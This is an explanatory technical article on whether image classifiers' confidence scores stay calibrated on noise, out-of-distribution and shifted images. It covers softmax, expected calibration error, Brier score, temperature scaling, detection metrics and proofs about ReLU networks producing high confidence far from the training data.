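# Testing whether image classifiers' confidence stays calibrated on noise, out-of-distribution and shifted images

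## Confidence, calibration and three kinds of unfamiliar image

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely those scores match how often the answers are right, and it becomes less reliable when the pictures don't resemble the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested an extreme case in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs, and it classified about 95% of the test photographs correctly. Then they gave it images of static, with every pixel a random draw from a Gaussian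 distribution. The network assigned each image to one of its ten classes, with an average confidence of 77%. A second network, which they had trained to read handwritten digits, averaged 91% confidence on static.

A random guess among ten classes would justify 10% confidence only if one of the classes were correct, and here none of them was.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative. A higher logit counts in favour of its class, but logits are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that class k, with logit zₖ, receives the probability

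pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over every class on the list. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse and the logits are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so "cat" gets 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. "Dog" gets 0.05 and "horse" 0.02.

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes. There is no output for "none of these", so the network must classify static as a cat, a dog or a horse. It could in principle spread the probability evenly, which would give a confidence of one third. This rarely happens, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute to the exponential in softmax, because it turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. For example, if the logits for "dog" and "horse" stay at 1 and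 0 while the logit for "cat" rises from 1 to 4 in steps of 1, the confidence goes from 0.42 to 0.67, 0.84 and 0.94.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only their differences, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. Confidence can therefore be high even when every logit is low, as long as one is far enough above the rest.

### Calibration and how to measure it

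Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that answers at 0.94 are right 94% of the time. One has to check. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If only 70 of 100 answers at 0.9 are right, the classifier is overconfident at that level; if 95 are right, it is underconfident. This definition applies only to the top answer, so it doesn't matter how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

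A single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla*, an Estonian article on a doctoral thesis about calibration, draws a comparison with weather forecasts. One dry hour does not refute an 80% chance of rain, so one has to collect many hours with that forecast and count the wet ones. Calibration therefore depends on both the classifier and the source of its images. The same network can be well calibrated on images from one source and badly calibrated on images from another, which is why it needs testing on unfamiliar images. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A program that answered "cat" with a confidence of 0.10 for every picture in a balanced ten-class test would be perfectly calibrated but correct only 10% of the time.

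In practice hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal, and overconfident groups fall below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

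ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the number of answers in total, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Take an invented test of 1,000 images in three groups:

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 0.55 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
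| Middle | 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| High confidence | 500 | 0.95 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075, or 7.5%. Two thirds of it comes from the high-confidence group, which has both the widest gap and the most answers. The low-confidence group is in fact underconfident, while the other two are overconfident, but the formula takes absolute values and so the direction disappears from the total. For that one needs the diagram. (The diagram has its own blind spot, since it does not show how many answers each group holds.)

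The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With all 1,000 answers in a single group, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.755, so the ECE is only 0.055. The classifier hasn't changed, but some of its underconfidence cancels some of its overconfidence within the group. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct an overconfident classifier is to shrink its logits. Temperature scaling divides them all by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 1 nothing changes, and the logits 4, 1 and 0 give "cat" a probability of 0.94. With T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The answer is still "cat", and the classifier's accuracy stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits. A temperature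 below 1 raises the confidence, to 0.997 at T = 0.5. The confidence approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and one third, an even split among the three classes, as T grows without limit.

The chosen T is the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on labelled images held out from training, with the network's weights unchanged. The loss on each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose the picture with logits 4, 1 and 0 is a cat. Raising T from 1 to 2 then increases the loss from 0.07 to 0.31. If the picture is a horse, the same change lowers the loss from 4.07 to 2.31. Because this decrease is much larger than the increase for a cat, a modest share of confident mistakes in the held-out images is enough to raise the chosen temperature.

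The best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss has a single lowest point as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature is zero, which gives every answer full confidence. That would be right for a classifier that never errs, but it's more likely that the held-out set is too small. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the chosen class. They trace the method back to David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probability forecasts for two outcomes were calibrated.

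However, the same temperature is applied to every image. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the held-out images come from the same distribution as the test images. A temperature chosen on clear photographs may not suit foggy ones.

### The overconfident networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues made calibration a central topic for neural networks by showing that it was much worse in newer networks. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a more recent 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. For most of the networks and datasets they tried, the ECE was between about 4% and 10%.

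Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, with batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training), and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these was the cause, but they offered a mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them. In one CIFAR-100 run, the loss on test images rose late in training while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found a compatible pattern in simpler networks on CIFAR-10, where the ECE rose with network complexity and fell as the training set grew.

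Guo and colleagues were surprised by how easily they could correct miscalibration on familiar images. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, adjusts each logit using all the others. On CIFAR-100, it required fitting about ten thousand parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.49%.

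Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) later found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer networks were underconfident on ordinary test photographs. However, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) still describes networks that become overconfident as training continues.

### Shifted, out-of-distribution and noise images

Guo and colleagues took their test images from the same source as their training images, so the test images were in-distribution. Images can depart from that source in several ways, and what a test can measure depends on how its images differ from the training images.

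A shifted image shows a known class but looks different from the training images. A photograph of a dog in fog, for example, still has a correct label. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It damages the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, including snow, motion blur, pixelation and added random noise, each at five levels of severity. Every damaged copy keeps the label of its original. Shift can also occur without artificial damage, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner.

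An out-of-distribution image shows none of the classes the classifier knows, so any label it chooses is wrong. One common test gives a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, requires that the two sets of classes in such a test not overlap. A classifier can be confident even when an image is very unlike its training set, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs has learned the features that separate those two animals. If an aeroplane happens to have one of these features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

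A noise image, like the static that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, contains no object. It could be counted as out-of-distribution because it shows none of the known classes, but it lacks the edges, surfaces and lighting that a photograph of a house number shares with the training photographs. A classifier's confidence can also differ between noise and unfamiliar photographs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-100 classifier, its confidence averaged 56% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes and 77% on Gaussian static.

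The easiest mistake is to confuse a noise image, which is pure static, with a noise corruption, which is random noise added to a real, labelled photograph. Both may involve "Gaussian noise", and a summary may use only that term. In ImageNet-C, the Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a picture taken in poor light. The object is still there, so the image has a correct label and one can measure whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Pure static has no correct label, so the test needs a score that doesn't depend on accuracy.

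Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, ran tests of both sorts on networks trained on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. Their main experiments used photographs of unseen classes and, separately, pure Gaussian noise. In an appendix, they added random perturbations of increasing size to real images. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then quickly climbed again as the images moved further from the training set. At a very large perturbation, its accuracy was down to 10%, the level of guessing. A test that stopped at mild noise would have shown only the fall in confidence. The experiment also shows that the border between shifted images and pure noise is not perfectly sharp, since enough added noise will hide the content of any photograph, even though its label stays the same.

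Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for several kinds of unfamiliar image. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate images that keep their labels from images of unseen categories, and note that researchers score the two differently, yet they call both "OoD". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines the term to cover any difference between training and test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel put static under the same heading as photographs of scenes. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that this ambiguity is risky because people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. It is safer to keep "out-of-distribution" for images of things outside the class list and to name shifted images and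 noise images separately, because a method that keeps confidence calibrated on grainy photographs of dogs may not help with static.

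## How confidence is scored with and without a right answer

Researchers usually score confidence on labelled images with the expected calibration error (ECE), and often report two other scores alongside it. Images with no right answer need different methods.

### Scores for labelled images

The Brier score is the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the truth. For one image it is

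Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The score for a test set is the average over its images. The picture from the previous section with probabilities of 0.94 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.02 for "horse" scores 0.007 if it does show a cat. If it shows a dog it scores 1.79, close to the maximum of 2.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the Brier score does not require grouping answers and uses the probabilities of all the classes, while the ECE uses only the top one. The Brier score is also proper, meaning that a classifier gets its best average score by reporting the true probabilities. But it mixes calibration with the difficulty of the images. A perfectly calibrated two-class classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 has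 a Brier score of 0.18. If fog lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 0.6, the score rises to 0.48, although the calibration is still perfect. A higher Brier score on damaged images therefore does not by itself show that the confidence has become misleading.

Thulasidasan and colleagues were most concerned about answers that are confident and wrong, and for these they defined the overconfidence error:

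OE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × confₘ × max(confₘ − accₘ, 0)

The overconfidence error uses the same groups as the ECE. A group adds to the total only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the extra factor confₘ gives more weight to high-confidence groups. In the previous section's invented test of 1,000 images, the low-confidence group was underconfident, so it adds nothing. The other two groups add 0.011 and 0.048, which gives a total of 0.059, compared with an ECE of 0.075.

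Minimising the overconfidence error on its own would be a mistake, because a classifier can reach zero by being underconfident everywhere. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw a shift towards underconfidence when they tested mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion. As they made the blending stronger, the overconfidence error kept falling, but the ECE eventually rose. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.023 without mixup, 0.019 with moderate mixup and 0.1 with strong mixup. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) also reports an underconfidence error, which shows whether a drop in overconfidence came with a rise in underconfidence.

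### What a low or high ECE can hide

The ECE can be well above zero for a classifier with no calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated such a classifier in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They gave it confidence scores distributed like those of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and made each answer right with probability equal to its confidence score. With 200 answers in 15 groups, the ECE was still consistently large across samples.

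Chance can give even a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE above zero. If a group holds ten answers at a confidence of 0.75, the classifier would need to get 7.5 of them right to match its confidence exactly, so the gap is at least 0.05. Because the ECE uses absolute values, the chance gaps in different groups add up instead of cancelling. Using more groups makes this worse because each holds fewer answers, but using fewer groups hides real calibration errors. Roelofs and colleagues found that on a finite sample the ECE can be too high or too low, and that the best number of groups grows with the sample size. A test on a few hundred labelled scans from a new hospital would have this problem.

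The bias can also change which recalibration method looks best. For ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three methods, and checked each choice against a more careful estimate of the true calibration error. The ECE led to the same choice as that estimate for only three networks, while their own variant of the ECE did so for seven. The variant puts equal numbers of answers in each group and uses as many groups as it can while accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes several other variants, including some without groups, but Roschewitz and colleagues say the ordinary ECE is still the most popular measure.

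Even in a large sample, opposite errors can cancel inside a group, as some did when the invented test had only one group. Suppose every answer in a group has a confidence of 0.8, and half the pictures are clear and half are foggy. If the classifier gets all the clear ones and 60% of the foggy ones right, the group's accuracy is 0.8 and its gap is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that neural networks tend to be so confident that one or two groups hold most of the answers, which gives opposite errors many chances to cancel.

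Nixon and colleagues also found that errors in different classes can cancel out. Histogram binning, a common recalibration method, replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its group on held-out images. On ImageNet it cut the ECE by more than three quarters, from 0.067 to 0.015. But when they calculated the error separately for each class and then averaged, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Their ranking of recalibration methods also changed "drastically" with the choice of measure, so a small difference in ECE between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

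*Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), a study of galaxy images, also reports the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one group. This reveals a small, badly calibrated group that the average would hide, but overconfident and underconfident predictions within a group can still cancel out.

A classifier can achieve a nearly perfect ECE with confidence scores that give no useful information about individual answers. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet. They kept all its answers but replaced every confidence score with the model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images.

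| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.227 |
| With temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.275 |

The last row is the best by accuracy and ECE alone, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The problem shows up in the Brier score and in the log loss (the loss used to fit the temperature), which more than doubled. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers, including Thulasidasan and colleagues', reported only accuracy, ECE and closely related metrics. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they ask new work to report a proper score as well.

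Using a different calibration measure would not necessarily help. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved that on any sample, replacing all the predictions with their average never increases the error on any of the calibration measures then known. In one of their examples, the true probabilities of a series of yes-or-no events are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. If only identical forecasts are grouped together, a forecaster who reports every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3, because almost every forecast is alone in its group and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Hartline and colleagues also constructed a measure without this flaw, which splits the predictions into two groups at a randomly chosen boundary, squares the total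 error in each, and averages over all possible boundaries.

### Grouping loss

The group of clear and foggy pictures above was calibrated as a whole, but the confidence was wrong for every picture in it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) measures how much this happens in real networks. It illustrates the problem with a calibrated classifier that gives a set of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. If everybody in one half of the set has cancer but only 20% of the other half do, then 0.6 is wrong for every patient.

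The grouping loss is the average squared distance between the true probability for each case and the average true probability among cases with the same confidence. For these patients the true probabilities are 1 and 0.2, both 0.4 away from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.16. It is one of three parts of the expected Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

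The calibration loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and is closely related to the ECE. The irreducible loss would remain even if the classifier predicted the true probabilities, because some images are ambiguous.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues could only set a lower bound on grouping loss, because nobody knows the true probability for a single photograph. They grouped images with similar confidence, then used a decision tree to divide each group into regions according to the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They compared the regions' accuracies on images they hadn't used to build the tree, and corrected for differences due to chance. If images with the same confidence are right 80% of the time in one region and 60% in another, there is grouping loss. The method can't detect variation within a region.

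They tested networks trained on ImageNet with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt Tiny, a fairly recent convolutional network, had a calibration loss of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to 0.000, but the estimated grouping loss stayed about the same, at 0.039. The network was still badly overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. An Inception network, by contrast, had a calibration loss of 0.200 and a lower bound of only 0.006 on its grouping loss.

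On ImageNet-C, at the highest severity and with the types of damage mixed at random, ConvNeXt Tiny's grouping loss was at least 0.008. The networks generally had a higher grouping loss when snow was the only type of damage. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that opposite errors from different types of damage partly cancel in the mixture. They could not find a substantial grouping loss in any network on the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. So a good ECE is least informative about individual images under shift, where people most need to know which answers to trust.

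### Why noise images cannot be calibrated

All these scores need a correct label. If a classifier with K classes receives images of static, every answer is wrong, so its accuracy is zero at every level of confidence. A calibrated classifier would therefore have zero confidence on them. But the K probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and no softmax classifier can be calibrated on these images.

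The lowest possible confidence is 0.001 with ImageNet's thousand classes, 0.1 with CIFAR-10's ten, and 0.5 with two classes, such as "diseased" and "healthy". A maximally uncertain two-class classifier therefore scores worse on static, by average confidence, than a thousand-class classifier with a confidence of 0.4, which is 400 times its minimum.

Here accₘ is zero in every group, so the ECE equals the average confidence no matter how one draws the groups, and it adds no information. The network that averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian static in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test had an ECE of 0.77 on those images.

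One response is to require high uncertainty on unfamiliar data, instead of confidence that matches an accuracy. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a paper on text classifiers, requires this of a well-calibrated model. This is a sensible goal, but it is a different property from calibration on labelled images, and a classifier can have either without the other.

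The simplest way to check for it is to plot a histogram of the confidence scores on the unfamiliar images. This is more informative than an average, since an average of 55% could mean that every image gets about 55%, or that half get 10% and half get 100%. Another option is the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when the split is even. Entropy separates cases that have the same confidence. With ten classes and natural logarithms, a classifier that is torn between two of them at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one class 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 1.79, out of a possible 2.30. But neither a histogram nor an entropy says whether the confidence on static is low enough to be useful, which depends on how confident the classifier is about ordinary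 images.

### Separating unfamiliar images from ordinary ones

Researchers therefore often test whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every ordinary image ranks above every unfamiliar one. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require correct labels for the unfamiliar images. It uses only the order of the scores, so the 1/K floor doesn't affect it directly.

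In use, however, a system needs a confidence threshold below which it gives no answer. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of ordinary ones. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still do poorly on this measure, because the AUROC is an average over all thresholds, including many that would reject far too many ordinary images to be practical. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on 266 ImageNet classes and tested it on images from 266 others. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the AUROC was 86.9%, but when they set the threshold to pass 95% of ordinary validation images, 62% of the images from unknown classes also passed.

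(Readers comparing papers should check what "positive" means. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz treat an alarm as a positive, so an unknown image that gets through is a false negative in their terms.)

### Counting unfamiliar images as errors, or adding a class

A tester can still use the ECE with unfamiliar images by mixing them into an ordinary test set and counting every answer on them as wrong. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy on 1,000 ordinary images and gives every answer 90% confidence, so its ECE is zero. If 200 noise images are added and also get 90% confidence, all 1,200 answers fall in one group. Of these, 900 are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If the noise images instead get 10% confidence, the lowest possible with ten classes, they form a separate group with an accuracy of zero. The ordinary images add nothing to the ECE, which is (200/1,200) × 0.10,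 or about 0.017.

The ECE depends on how many noise images are in the test set, which has nothing to do with the classifier. With 10 noise images at 90% confidence instead of 200, the ECE would be 0.009, and with 1,000 it would be 0.45. ECEs from studies that use different mixtures therefore aren't comparable.

The other convention gives unfamiliar images a right answer by adding a class for "none of these". *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) labels every image from outside the class list as class K + 1 and calculates the ECE over ordinary and unfamiliar images together. This removes the 1/K problem, because the classifier can now be both confident and right about static. It also changes the ideal confidence on noise images from the lowest possible value, which is best when the tester counts them as errors, to a probability of 1 for "none of these".

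The classifier has no training images for the extra class, so that class's probability has to be set some other way. The usual method gives "none of these" a probability of 1 when some measure of uncertainty is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that all-or-nothing decisions like this are bound to be miscalibrated. If the threshold rejects the most uncertain 5% of ordinary images, as is common, then 50 of the 1,000 in the example get full confidence in a wrong answer. Even if the system recognises all 200 noise images and stays calibrated on the other 950 ordinary images, its ECE is 50/1,200, or 0.042. Its log loss is infinite, because it gives the true class of those 50 images a probability of zero. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's own method makes the extra class's probability vary smoothly with uncertainty.

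### Good separation with bad calibration, and the reverse

The AUROC and the ECE can also give opposite results on the mixture of 1,000 ordinary and 200 noise images. In each of these four cases, the classifier gets 900 of the ordinary images right and the tester counts the noise images as errors.

| Confidence on ordinary images | Confidence on noise images | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 50% |
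| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 100% |

In the third case, the classifier is underconfident on photographs and heavily overconfident on noise. The two errors cancel exactly, so its ECE is perfect even though its confidence doesn't distinguish photographs from noise. This is the same trick Chidambaram and Ge use, with 0.75 as the accuracy on the whole mixture. In the fourth case, a threshold of 0.97 would separate the two kinds of image perfectly, but a person who took 0.95 as the chance that an answer is right would be wrong about every noise image.

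Real networks show milder versions of this. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also trained classifiers on softened labels, in which the true class counts for a little less than 1 and the others for a little more than 0. Compared with normal training, this improved the ECE on ordinary images from 0.050 to 0.035 but reduced the AUROC for unknown classes from 86.9% to 84.3%.

The effect of temperature scaling on separation is harder to determine. Temperature scaling never changes which class wins on a given image, but with three or more classes it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Suppose one image has logits of 3, 0 and −10 and another has 4, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the second has the higher confidence, 0.96 against 0.95. At T = 2 the first does, 0.82 against 0.79. When Thulasidasan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, the AUROC for noise images fell from 73% to 54%, which they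 attributed to lower confidence on both noise and familiar images. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering all the scores without reordering them would leave the AUROC unchanged. In Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's test, the AUROC barely changed, from 86.9% to 86.4%. The two tests used different networks and different unfamiliar images, so their results don't support a general rule about how temperature scaling affects separation.

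## What can be proved about confidence far from the training images

The scores in the previous section cover the images in a test set, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many images, including ones that nobody has tried. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training images in almost any direction. No real image lies that far out, so the theorem doesn't establish how confident such a network will be on an image of static.

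### Why confidence grows in a ReLU network

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, t), which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network combines these units with linear layers, such as convolutions, and with average or maximum pooling. The ResNets in earlier sections are ReLU networks. Their batch normalisation doesn't change this, because at test time it only multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers.

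A unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. For images that turn on exactly the same units, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. These images form a region with flat sides, and the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Max pooling divides the regions further but doesn't change the argument. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many regions.

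Multiplying every pixel value in an image x by a growing number α moves the point αx along a ray from the origin, which is an all-black image. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. So the ray visits each region at most once, and eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region the logit for class k is

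zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds the region's pixel weights for class k and aₖ is a constant. The number vₖ · x is the slope of the logit along the ray. If class k has the largest slope, its lead over any other class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ, which grows without limit. In terms of these leads, the softmax formula becomes

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−lead over class j))

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

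The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in any region. "Almost any direction" excludes only directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes is enough to see this happen. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and let the logits be 2h₁ for "cat" and h₂ for "dog". Starting from the image (0.6, 0.2), the ray gives:

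| α | h₁ | h₂ | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | dog | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | cat | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | cat | 0.98 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 4 | cat | 0.99995 |

The first unit switches on at α = 1.25, and from there the lead of "cat" over "dog" is 1.2α − 2. The confidence falls to 0.5 at about α = 1.67, where the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", and then rises towards 1. The theorem only describes confidence far along the ray. Closer in, confidence can rise or fall, and the proof does not give the value of α at which it becomes high.

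This small network breaks the theorem's condition in one region. In the direction (−1, 0.5), both units stay off however large α becomes, so both logits are zero and the confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider such a region hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless the output there is constant, but they don't prove that training prevents such regions.

Temperature scaling doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training images. With T = 2, the confidence at α = 10 is 0.993 instead of 0.99995, but at α = 20 it is 0.99998. Any fixed temperature only moves the high confidence further out, so Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to change.

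### Radial basis functions

An older type of network has the opposite property. A radial basis function network compares an input x with each training image xₗ and calculates the logits as

zₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance between the two images, γ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades, and the coefficients cₖₗ come from training. A ReLU unit that is on responds more strongly the further the input moves in its direction, whereas here every term fades with distance. Far from all the training images the logits are all close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K.

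Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, confidence can't exceed 0.51 at any distance above about 2.5. They described a similar result for neural networks as "a very important open problem".

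### Images have limited room

A pixel value normally lies between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the image furthest from all-black is all-white, at a distance of √3072, or about 55. The theorem gives no reason to think that 55 is far enough. A noise image can hardly be scaled up without leaving the normal range. If each value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the largest is almost certainly above 0.99, and multiplying the image by even 1.02 pushes that value above 1.

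Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up such noise before ordinary networks classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. None of the inputs scaled by these factors is a valid image. Their proposed method of training against noise images raised the factor in three of the four cases, but it remained finite in all four.

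They then clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1, and the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. These are valid images, but they no longer look like static. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at exactly 1, so the picture is nearly white with darker specks. The proof covers only inputs that can keep moving outwards, so the high confidence on these images is an experimental finding, and how a network treats static also has to be tested.

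### Networks with layer normalisation

The proof also requires the network to be linear within regions, which vision transformers are not. They use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a set of values and divides the result by its standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30. Once α is large, increasing it further barely changes the layer's output, so the logits stop growing.

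Layer normalisation can keep a classifier's confidence below 100%, but the limit can be too close to 100% to matter in practice. Many vision transformers apply it just before their last linear layer. It turns 768 values, a common size, into a vector of length √768, or about 27.7, whatever the image. If there are two classes and their weights in the last layer differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between the logits can't exceed 27.7, leaving constants and learned scale factors aside. A gap that large gives a confidence within a trillionth of 1.

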